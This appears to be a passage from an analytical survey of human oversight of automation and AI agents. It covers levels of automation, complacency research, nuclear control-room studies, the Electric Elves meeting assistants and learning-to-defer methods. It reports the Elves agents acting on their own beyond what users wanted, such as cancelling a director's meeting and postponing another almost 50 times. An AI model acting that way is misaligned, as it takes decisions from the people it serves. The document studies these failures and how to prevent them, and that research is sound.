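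The AI might be able to predict some of its own failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying them. All were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. ChatGPT's record on the geometry conjectures was similar. In Gans's model, such a noisy signal gives users some of the benefit of knowing where the AI will fail, provided they judge the signal's reliability from measured results.

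### Which assumptions matter

In the inspection paradox, any uneven spacing of the pylons makes the plain and experienced averages differ, and random scatter makes them differ by a factor of 2. The paradox doesn't even require tasks to lie on a line.

The assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly matters much more. Developers have good reason to train models on what people ask most often, so everyday tasks may cluster where the pylons are close together. If 80% of tasks fell on the short spans, the average users experience would be $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 8 = 3.2$ metres, and the test with one question per span would be too pessimistic. Gans recommends weighting test results by how often users face each kind of task, which would correct the error whether the test was too pessimistic or too optimistic.

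Gans's model links error to distance from known answers by assuming a random walk. Some failures don't fit this, such as the inaccurate mouse clicks that caused most of the OSWorld failures. Gans also assumes that doing without the AI has the same value on every task. But people's ability varies across tasks too, and the consultants were good at the brand problem, so relying on GPT-4 there was especially harmful.

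Gans assumes that users know how good the AI is on average and are uncertain only about where it fails. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead models people who overestimate or underestimate how much a larger AI improves their results. It cites evidence that unreliable advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. People this overconfident would keep using an AI that Gans's users would rightly refuse.

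The experiment with consultants supports Gans's claim that professionals can fail to notice where an AI is weak, but the support is not independent, because Gans cites the experiment as part of the motivation for his model. The experiment also does not test the inspection paradox, because the researchers chose the tasks themselves instead of sampling them from the consultants' ordinary work. The consultants also had more information than Gans's users, since they could have checked GPT-4's answer against the interview notes. A direct test would measure an AI's error rate on each kind of task in a real job, then check whether the kinds it handles badly make up a larger share of the job than of the benchmark the employer relied on when buying it.

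## Cockpits and control rooms: levels of automation

The consultants at Boston Consulting Group had the final say over GPT-4's advice, but many accepted it when it was wrong. Pilots, air traffic controllers and power-plant operators have supervised imperfect machines for far longer. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how much those machines should do and how supervising them affects people.

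### Ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale in a 1978 MIT report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Later researchers usually give it in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
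| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

From level 6 upwards, the computer has decision authority because it can act without anyone's prior approval. How much authority it has at level 6 depends on the time allowed for objections, because a person who would have real control with an hour has very little with three seconds. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out after the computer acts, which matters because people have to know about a mistake to undo it.

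### Four stages

A single level of automation for a whole system doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

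For example, software can help an air traffic controller keep aircraft apart. At the first stage, it collects positions, heights and flight plans. It can show all of this information or, at a higher level of automation, highlight some of it and hide some. At the second stage, it projects each aircraft's path and may warn that two of them will pass too close in eight minutes. At the third, it can list several ways to separate them, recommend one, or choose one itself. At the fourth, either the controller reads the instruction over the radio or the software sends it directly to the cockpit.

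Such software could be highly automated at the first two stages and still leave every choice to the controller. But the early stages can limit those choices. If the software wrongly classifies an aircraft as irrelevant and hides it, the controller won't think of moving it.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on the people who use it, mainly on mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is about to happen), complacency and loss of skill. Suppose the software gathers and analyses all the data, recommends one manoeuvre, and leaves the air traffic controller to send it. With 20 aircraft in the sector, 190 pairs could come into conflict, so automatic analysis saves a lot of work. The controller's awareness may suffer a little without the practice of comparing the pairs. If the software also chose and sent the instructions, the controller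 might not know why an aircraft was climbing, and would get less practice at resolving conflicts.

Reliability and the consequences of errors come second in the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one pair of aircraft in a thousand is in conflict, and the software catches 99% of conflicts but raises a false alarm for 1% of the other pairs. Among 100,000 pairs, it would give 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones. If the software only warns, the controller needs just a quick look to deal with each false alarm. If it rerouted aircraft on every warning, it would order about ten unnecessary manoeuvres for each necessary one, and some of those could create new conflicts. Accuracy that is good enough for analysis can therefore be far too low for action. A designer who found this would lower the level of automation at the last two stages and assess the design again.

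### Better most of the time, worse when it fails

The expected-cost rule compares a machine with a person whose error rate is fixed, but in practice that rate may depend on how much the machine has been doing. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain that a higher degree of automation (DOA) is expected to improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but to make performance worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls" (Wickens, 2021).

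The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. They pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level at the same stage, or also took over a later stage. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers checked whether the more automated conditions in each experiment also ranked higher on a given outcome. They treated conditions as tied if the difference was not statistically significant.

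They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. An experiment with four conditions has six pairs. If five agree and one disagrees, tau is 4/6, or 0.67. The averages across experiments were as follows.

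| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | -0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | -0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | -0.29 |

The improvement in routine performance is the best-supported of these results. The effect on workload varied widely around its average. Automation reduced workload in six experiments, showed no relation to it in four, and strongly increased it in two. The results for awareness were similarly mixed.

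The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation that also helped choose the action. Tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to -0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers argued that this happens because choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember an answer better if they came up with it. They advised leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever those people may have to take over.

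The evidence for that advice is weaker than the figure of -0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of -0.82 and -1, and both came from the same Berlin research group. The researchers also noticed the steeper pattern only after searching the results for a possible explanation. The idea is plausible, but two experiments are limited support for a general design rule.

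Rankings also can't show whether the trade is worth making. Suppose more automation gains $G$ on each case where it works and loses $H$ on each case where it fails. It pays on average if the share of cases in which it fails is below

$$\frac{G}{G+H}$$

If $G$ is 1 and $H$ is 199, the limit is one failure in 200 cases. The meta-analysis indicates that $G$ and $H$ tend to grow together, but a hospital or an airline would need to know how much each one grows.

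### Complacency and loss of skill

Complacency means watching a machine less closely than its failures warrant, usually because it has worked well for a long time. A complacent operator may miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow a wrong recommendation without checking it against the instruments. Both mistakes become easier to make as the machine improves. Someone who reviews 200 decisions a day from a system that errs once in a thousand will see about one error per working week, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that rare.

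A more reliable machine can therefore lead to more errors getting through. In an invented example, a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and its reviewer catches 90 of them, so 10 get through. An update halves the errors to 50, but the reviewer relaxes and now catches only 70%, so 15 get through. This is why a reviewer's catch rate should be measured again after each improvement to the system. Azevedo's formula for what a reviewer adds, for instance, would give the wrong answer with an outdated catch rate.

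Loss of skill develops more slowly than complacency. A pilot who rarely flies by hand gets worse at it, and then has to do it when the autopilot disengages, often in bad weather or after an instrument has failed. Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem when they have to take back control. Complacency and loss of skill also make each other worse, because a person who notices a failure late has less time to deal with it and is less practised at doing so.

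Accident records fit this account. Gawron's 2019 catalogue lists 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation. About 58% involved crews who had lost track of what was happening, and about 27% involved confusion over what the automation was doing. These cases show that trained professionals run into these problems in real cockpits, but they don't establish that automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because the catalogue leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident.

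Training might help. None of the 18 experiments let participants practise with failing automation beforehand, although other research has found that such practice changes how people use it. The experiments may also have made monitoring unusually hard, because in most laboratory studies the automation fails at random and participants can't learn when to pay attention. Failures in a cockpit or control room tend to depend on circumstances that experienced operators can learn to watch for. Current AI models may be more like the automation in laboratory studies, given how poorly people predict where the models will fail.

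### The nuclear control room

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator.

Each of the eight crews worked under all four conditions, following operating procedures by hand or with one of three increasing degrees of help from software. In each scenario, they first tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the plant no longer met the conditions for its next step. Later, a fault elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system into use again. The crew had to close a separate block valve quickly or the reactor would lose coolant. Some crews worked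 this out, some tried less effective methods, and some never solved the problem.

More automation made no significant difference to how well crews handled the failure or to their workload. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction from the meta-analysis. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores.

Among their five objections, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that a valve had failed, not the software helping the crew. If the software was working properly, more of it might well improve the handling of a broken valve. This is a fair point about what the experiment tested, but the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. When software stops because a valve is stuck, the operators have to finish the job themselves, as they would if the software itself had failed. Mica Endsley, a prominent defender of the trade-off,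 agreed that the failure was realistic enough to count.

They also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important readings such as pressure or temperature had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. An operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Because the ratings were collected after the scenario, a crew could also score well even if it understood the problem only well after it needed to act. The rise in awareness is therefore weaker evidence against the trade-off than it first appears.

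The crews reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation. Wickens and colleagues thought the study gave these ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning argue for discounting them on the grounds that people may dislike unfamiliar software for other reasons, and that ratings alone can't show that performance suffered.

With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning addressed this by adding comparable data from two more scenarios. The differences in response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). By their estimate, the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size (its statistical power). A large effect is therefore unlikely in this setting, though a small one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

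The last objection was that the study didn't measure routine performance. Without that measure, it can't show whether automation brought the usual benefits, so it can't test the whole trade-off. It can still test whether people cope worse when something goes wrong, which matters more for safety.

Other experiments with professionals don't settle the matter. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined the four experiments in the meta-analysis that used people other than students. Three measured awareness, and none of those found that automation changed it. But one had only six participants, and another had three in each condition. In the third, 20 air traffic controllers used software that warned of conflicts. They did better with the software than without it when it worked, and tended to do worse when it was unreliable, though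 the second difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). Non-significant results from such small groups are weak evidence that there is no effect.

On balance, a trade-off of some kind seems likely, since the laboratory results, the accident records and the crews' own ratings all suggest one. Its size for experienced professionals is unknown. A designer can't infer that size from the level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning object most to using the levels this way.

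### The case against levels

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) trace their disillusionment through a series of simulator studies, mostly at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, that began in 1997. They object partly that designers would need a great deal of human performance data, matched to the conditions of each new system, to predict how people will perform at each level of automation. They agree with a researcher who wrote in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would.

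They also report that practitioners have tried levels and given them up. Several airlines' policies first ranked cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the many possible combinations can't be ranked from least to most automated. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone present had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

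The airlines' experience is a stronger objection to the single ten-level scale than to the four-stage model, which already allows different levels in different parts of a system. But each stage can contain several functions. An autopilot and an automatic throttle both carry out actions, and a crew may want one without the other. Once a designer gives each function its own level, the scale no longer simplifies much.

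Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object to dividing up the work at all. Asking which tasks belong to the machine suggests that person and machine can work separately, but in much work each depends on the other throughout. They propose going through the steps of a job and asking who can do each one, who could help, and what person and machine would need from each other. The three needs that recur are to see what the other is doing, to predict what it will do next, and to influence it.

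For air traffic control, this view shifts the question from who should choose the manoeuvre to what information the controller and the software each have that the other lacks. The software may be better at projecting 190 pairs of paths, while the controller may have just heard a pilot ask to avoid a storm. A good design would let the controller tell the software about the storm and see how its recommendation changed. Raising or lowering the level of automation would not provide that by itself. On this view, making a machine more autonomous can make the team worse if the machine also becomes harder to follow and redirect.

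Designing for mutual dependence takes more work, because someone has to analyse each step of the job. It also doesn't settle who may act without approval when the controller and the software disagree with a minute left to act. An organisation still has to decide this, and the distinction between levels 5 and 6 makes the choice clear. Jamieson and Skraaning are themselves wary of replacing levels with any other single idea, including teamwork.

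Defenders of levels of automation don't claim that levels settle a design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that researchers can answer some of the doubts about the usefulness of levels by simplifying the model in places and elaborating it in others. David Kaber, whose doubts Wickens was answering, wanted more finely graded models and was reluctant to drop levels without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model which predicts badly isn't worth keeping just because nobody has a better one. That seems right if the aim is to predict how people will perform, but less convincing if the aim is only to describe who may do what, since a description can be useful without predicting anything.

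### What scales for AI agents keep and drop

Recent scales for AI agents use levels mostly in this descriptive way. Feng and colleagues define five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer), keeping the 1978 scale's main idea of ranking systems by how much they leave to a person. Their approver resembles the person at level 5 but approves only consequential steps, while the agent takes minor ones by itself. Their observer, who can read the agent's logs, is close to the person at level 8.

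The five roles have no clear counterpart to level 6, where the system announces what it will do and waits a set time for a veto. Level 6 could be useful for an agent that prepares refunds or deletes old files, since work can continue without the user's constant attention. It protects the user only if they are likely to see the notice in time.

The roles also don't distinguish between the four stages. An agent writing a market report might search for sources without supervision, while its user decides which conclusions to draw and whether to send the report to a client. "Collaborator" loosely describes that arrangement but doesn't specify which choices belong to the user. Setting a level of automation for each stage would make that clear and better suit agents with uneven competence. For example, the agents in *OmnilingualGAIA2* were much better at searching than at handling ambiguous requests,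 which is a reason to give them more freedom in gathering information than in acting on it.

Most importantly, a list of roles leaves out the older research on how each arrangement affects the person. It doesn't include measurements of how often approvers start approving work without checking it, or how well they could take over from the agent. A user who moves from collaborator to approver largely stops choosing actions, and the 2014 meta-analysis found that performance fell most sharply after that step. The evidence for that fall is thin, but an employer can test for it cheaply by giving approvers a few cases with the agent switched off, slipping some known errors into the agent's work, and comparing the results with those from before the agent took over.

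## Electric Elves: office software that chose when to ask

Software that asks office workers for a decision can't count on an answer in time. Unlike pilots and reactor operators, who are usually at their posts, office workers may be driving, at lunch or in another meeting. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran into this problem in 2000 with the Electric Elves, a set of software assistants they had built for their own group.

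*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes office software that gave each user an assistant called Friday. Friday used the user's calendar, computer activity and a GPS receiver on a handheld computer to estimate where they were. If the user seemed likely to miss the start of a meeting, Friday could postpone it, cancel it or tell the others to begin. The software also ordered lunch by fax, tracked visitors' flights and held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Its design is an example of adjustable autonomy, in which control passes between person and machine during the work.

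### The first version

At first, Friday learned from its user when to act alone. If a meeting had a problem, Friday suggested a remedy, such as a five-minute delay, and asked whether it should make such decisions itself in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into two sets of rules, one for choosing the remedy and one for deciding whether to ask the user first. The rules were based on facts such as the user's location and the number of attendees.

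*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) reports a two-week trial with five people. One user's Friday agent made no mistakes in the second half of its 20 meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. Another user chose different remedies from one meeting to the next. That user's agent kept making mistakes and got no autonomy.

When Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it asked and then waited indefinitely, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore had Friday act on its own best guess if the user had not answered after five minutes.

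This helped, but round-the-clock use then led to what *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) calls dramatic failures. Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled his meeting with the division director, and later volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when he didn't answer in time. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

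### Why a good record was not enough

Ten meetings without a mistake are little evidence of reliability, because software that gets a quarter of its meetings wrong would still get ten in a row right about one time in 18. Two of the failures came from rules that C4.5 had generalised too far from a few examples.

Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose wrongly cancelling a meeting does as much harm as 100 needless five-minute delays. An assistant that wrongly cancels one meeting in 100 and makes no other mistakes is right 99% of the time, yet it does as much harm as one that needlessly delays every meeting by five minutes.

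The time limit applied only to decisions that Friday had learned to leave to its user. Friday's record on the decisions users had handed over was a poor guide to how well it would make these, but if the user didn't respond within five minutes, Friday had the authority to decide anyway.

The 50 postponements were a different kind of error. Each one correctly followed a learned rule, so judging each decision separately could have produced a record of almost 50 successes. The harm came from their combined delay of about four hours. Scerri and colleagues think C4.5 might eventually have learned to handle such cases, but only with a very large amount of training data.

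### Horvitz's threshold

Horvitz had already published a rule in 1999 that takes the size of each mistake into account. It guided LookOut, his calendar assistant.

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, since the software either acts or does not, and the user either wants the action or does not. Two differences between these values matter. Let $M$ be the loss from doing nothing when the user wanted help, and $F$ the loss from acting when they did not. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the action, doing nothing loses $pM$ on average and acting loses $(1-p)F$. Acting is therefore better when

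$$p > p^* = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The threshold is 75% if an unwanted appointment is three times as bad as a missed one, and 99% if a wrong cancellation is 100 times as bad as a missed cancellation.

Asking the user is a third option. If asking carries a loss of $a$ whatever the user wants, it is better than doing nothing when $p$ is above $a/M$, and acting is better than asking when $p$ is above $1-a/F$. With $a=0.2$, these thresholds are 20% and 93%, as in the earlier LookOut example. As $a$ increases, the range of $p$ in which asking is best narrows, and it disappears when $a$ reaches $MF/(M+F)$, which is 0.75 in this example.

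The thresholds also change with the user's situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting rises. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, so the threshold falls.

This rule would have made Friday much more cautious about cancelling a meeting with the division director, provided that its probabilities were accurate. It would not have covered what Friday should do when the user didn't answer. LookOut waited for a while, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, and then apologised and disappeared. That was reasonable because a user who wanted an appointment could still create one, but when Friday did nothing, other people were kept waiting.

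### Planning who decides, and for how long

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is an ordered plan of who controls a decision and for how long, and it can include actions that allow more time, such as postponing the meeting. In their notation, H gives control to the human, A lets the agent decide and D is an action that allows more time. The Elves' faulty rule was H(5)A, under which the agent asked the user, waited up to five minutes and then decided. Under HDA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides if there is still none.

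The expected utility of a strategy is

$$EU=\int_0^\infty P(t)\,\bigl[EQ(t)-W(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

Here $t$ is the time of the decision, and $P(t)$ is its probability density. $EQ(t)$ is the expected quality of a decision by whoever is in control at time $t$, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. $W(t)$ is the harm from having had no decision until then. It grows up to a deadline, after which waiting does no further harm. The integral averages expected quality minus the harm from waiting over all possible decision times.

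Suppose the agent postpones the meeting at time $\Delta$, by an amount $v$, at a cost $c$. For later decisions, $W(t)$ becomes

$$W(\Delta)+\bigl[W(t-v)-W(\Delta-v)\bigr]+c$$

The first term is the waiting cost so far. The bracket is the waiting cost since the postponement, calculated with the clock set back by $v$. The last term is the cost of disrupting people's plans.

In an invented example, Friday asks its user at 2:50 about a 3:00 meeting. The user's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 2. Keeping the others waiting deducts a total of 4 points by 3:10, 12 by 3:20 and 40 by 3:30. The deduction stops growing after that because they have given up. Postponing the meeting by ten minutes deducts 1 point. The user has a 50% chance of answering in each ten-minute period, and any answer arrives at the end of the period.

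If Friday asks and waits, it has a 1/2 chance of getting an answer by 3:00, worth 10. It has a 1/4 chance of getting one at 3:10, worth 6 after a penalty for waiting, and a 1/8 chance of getting one at 3:20, worth -2. The remaining 1/8 chance is of a later answer, worth -30. Asking and waiting is therefore worth 2.5 on average.

Now suppose Friday postpones the meeting at 3:00 if it has no answer, and decides at 3:10 if it still has none. An answer by 3:00 is again worth 10, one at 3:10 is worth 9, and Friday's own decision is worth 1. If the chances of these outcomes are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the average value is 7.5. The table also includes two other plans and shows results for users who answer more or less quickly.

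| Plan | 90% chance of an answer per period | 50% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide at once | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ask and wait | 9.5 | 2.5 | -20.5 |
| Ask, then decide at 3:00 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Ask, delay the meeting, then decide | 9.8 | 7.5 | 2.6 |

The delay improves most on deciding at 3:00 with the 50% user, because a quick user rarely needs the extra time and a slow one rarely answers within it. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern with their own cost functions. In the 50% case, the delay is worthwhile only if it costs less than 4. They estimate that the real cost varies about tenfold, since a small informal meeting is far easier to move than a lecture to a full room at five on a Friday.

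Taking back control after a time limit makes sense when each extra minute of delay does more harm than the last, as it may for people sitting in a meeting room, or when silence suggests that the user is away. If each minute does the same harm and the user is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the first, the expected harm from waiting for an answer never changes. In that case, if asking was worthwhile to begin with, the software should keep waiting.

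### Seven months of use

Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process to choose between strategies. This standard method works out the best action in each possible situation from the chances of moving between situations and the gains and losses along the way. One meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had answered. Under one resulting policy, the software asked the user five minutes before the meeting, waited until five minutes after the start, and then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes.

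The new version never repeated the four failures. Friday asked before cancelling a meeting because a wrong cancellation now carried a large penalty. One long delay scored better than many short ones, and Friday could not postpone the same meeting more than three times. Its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early.

Ten people used the Elves heavily between June and December 2000. Chalupsky and colleagues report that the Elves monitored 1,128 meetings and rescheduled 230 of them automatically, while people rescheduled another 55 by hand. Scerri and colleagues report nearly 700 monitored meetings, so the two papers probably counted differently. In both accounts, the software often acted alone, but users still often stepped in.

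This is good evidence that the new version was better, but weaker evidence that it needed such elaborate mathematics. The users included its designers, and there was no comparison group. A limit on postponements and a ban on unapproved cancellations might alone have prevented several of the failures. For choosing speakers, the researchers found they could replace the decision process with three lines of code for "ask, then decide", because conditions varied little between auctions.

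Users could also set rules that took priority over expected utility. Some rules forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others made it ask the user in certain situations. Users also adapted to the software. Some arrived a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The Elves posted people's locations on a web page, which users felt reduced their privacy. In a retrospective also called *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) list privacy and office social norms among the project's lessons.

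When Scerri and colleagues raised the value their model placed on other people's time, Friday unexpectedly asked its user in more situations at first, and then in fewer. Friday could decide alone when waiting did little harm, because its mistakes did little harm too, but it could not risk a slow answer when waiting was very harmful. Higher stakes therefore don't always justify more human control if the harm comes from delay.

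### Estimating the person as well as the machine

Both methods require an estimate of how good the machine's decisions are. LookOut's thresholds work only if the classifier that supplies its probabilities is well calibrated. Horvitz's team first trained that classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If far fewer than half of a user's real messages concern scheduling, such a classifier may overestimate how often the user wants help.

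Choosing a strategy also requires an estimate of how soon a person will answer. For the Elves, the average response time was five minutes at a workstation, an hour on a handheld computer, and two days for a question about giving a presentation. Horvitz's rule requires one too, at least implicitly, because when delay does harm, the downside of asking depends on the length of the wait.

These estimates can change who should decide. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.8 if Friday decided alone and 41.9 if it asked the user first and decided later if necessary. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both plans scored 14.6, so asking gained nothing. In the model, Friday was equally competent whether its user was in the office or away.

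Some other figures are hard to take literally. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored about $-2\times10^{17}$ for that large meeting, because the model assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Small changes to the penalties had little effect on the policy near the settings the Elves used, but changed it sharply elsewhere.

The model also relied on the assumption that users always answered correctly, which is optimistic given what is known about complacent supervisors. It treated each decision separately, although Scerri and colleagues recognised that people are less likely to answer any one request promptly when they receive many. This problem matters more for an employee who supervises dozens of agents than it did for a researcher with one.

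### Language-model agents and slow approvers

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) tests whether language models can choose well between acting and asking. A model makes a prediction in a task such as loan approval or content moderation, then either acts on it or passes the decision to a person. If an error costs ten times as much as the person's labour, the model should act only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Overconfident models acted too often, and underconfident ones asked too often. Stating the costs in the prompt had no effect by itself, but it helped reasoning models when combined with extended thinking. An organisation may therefore do better by applying the threshold in ordinary code, using measured success rates. Developers can also train a model to choose which cases to pass to a person, as researchers have done with medical images.

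A fixed confidence threshold may suit one job and fail in another. In *Value of Information* (2026), the model estimates how much an answer would improve its result, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden on the user. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's three options to four: staying silent, asking, assisting (for example with a draft) and acting. It also weighs privacy and the difficulty of undoing mistakes, but argues that no benefit, however large, should make up for a lack of authorisation. The Elves' user-set rules followed the same principle.

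Some current designs don't account for delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent ask a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit, regardless of how long the person will take to answer. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that escalates a decision stops until someone with more authority responds. This is the "ask and wait" plan that left the Elves' users sitting in meeting rooms. It suits an agent preparing a report due next week, but not one responding to a computer intrusion.

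Coding assistants already pause for permission before some actions, and the wait can be long. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) puts human approvals at minutes to hours, using 30 minutes as a reference. It studies a problem the Elves did not have. Keeping a paused agent's working data ready on a graphics processor takes up capacity that could serve other users.

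Delay can be added to the expected-cost rule. If each minute of waiting costs $c$ and a person takes $r$ minutes on average to decide, the system should decide when

$$e_a L+m<e_p L+w+cr$$

Suppose an error costs $100, the AI errs in 8% of cases and a person in 5%, the person's time costs $1 and monitoring is free. If the person can answer immediately, the expected cost is $8 for the AI and $6 for the person, so the person should decide. If the person takes 30 minutes to answer, the AI should decide when delay costs more than about $0.07 per minute. The wait doesn't make the AI more competent, so it may be better to find a faster approver or a harmless way to gain time.

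To apply this rule, an organisation has to measure $r$ properly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording the time until a person acknowledges a handover, the time until they are competently in control, and what the agent does in between. If a reviewer opens a request after two minutes but needs another 20 to understand it, the delay is 22 minutes, but a log of first responses alone would show only two.

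## Medical images: software that chooses which cases a doctor decides

The designers of the Electric Elves assumed that users were always right. A hospital often doesn't have to assume this about its doctors, because its archives record what a doctor concluded from each scan and what later tests showed. In an approach called learning to defer, researchers can use such records to train software that predicts, for each new image, whether the doctor or the AI model is more likely to be right.

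### The ideal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the job between two functions. The classifier $h$ gives a diagnosis $h(x)$ for an image $x$. The rejector $r$ looks at the same image and outputs 0 if the classifier should decide or 1 if the expert should. If $y$ is the correct diagnosis and $m$ is the expert's, the combined error rate is

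$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The combined error includes only the mistakes made by whoever decides each case, so a classifier can be very inaccurate on the cases it passes to the doctor without raising that error.

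The error is lowest when the classifier always picks the likeliest diagnosis and the rejector defers whenever

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The software should defer to the expert when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right on similar images. Suppose 70% of patients whose X-rays look like a certain image have pneumonia. The best classifier says "pneumonia" and is right 70% of the time. The software should defer if the radiologist is right about 85% of such images, but decide if the radiologist is right about only 60%. A radiologist can beat even the best possible classifier by knowing something the image doesn't show, such as the patient's history.

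This version weights all mistakes equally and leaves out the radiologist's time. A hospital can add a penalty for each deferral, much as Horvitz did for interruptions.

### Training software to follow it

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the software has to learn from past cases. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, because a small adjustment to the software usually leaves it unchanged, so developers can't tell which way to adjust next. They therefore minimise a smoother quantity, called a surrogate loss.

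Mozannar and Sontag's loss treats "defer" as one more possible diagnosis. For $K$ diagnoses, the software produces scores $g_1(x),\dots,g_K(x)$ and an extra score $g_\perp(x)$ for deferring, and it takes the option with the highest score. A standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$s_k(x)=\frac{e^{g_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}}$$

The sum covers all the diagnoses and the option to defer. The loss for one past case is then

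$$L_{CE}=-\log s_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp(x)$$

The first term shrinks as the correct diagnosis gets a larger share. The second term applies only if the expert was right about this case, and it shrinks as deferring gets a larger share.

For example, half-trained software might look at an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia and give shares of 0.4 to "pneumonia", 0.4 to "no pneumonia" and 0.2 to "defer". If the radiologist correctly diagnosed pneumonia, the loss is $-\ln 0.4-\ln 0.2$, or 2.53, and training raises the shares of both "pneumonia" and "defer". If the radiologist missed it, the loss is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92, and training raises only the share of "pneumonia".

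Over many similar images, these adjustments settle into a balance. If 70% of the patients have pneumonia and the radiologist is right 85% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the three shares are in the ratio 0.70 to 0.30 to 0.85. The table shows the result for two radiologists.

| Radiologist is right about | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Defer | Who decides |
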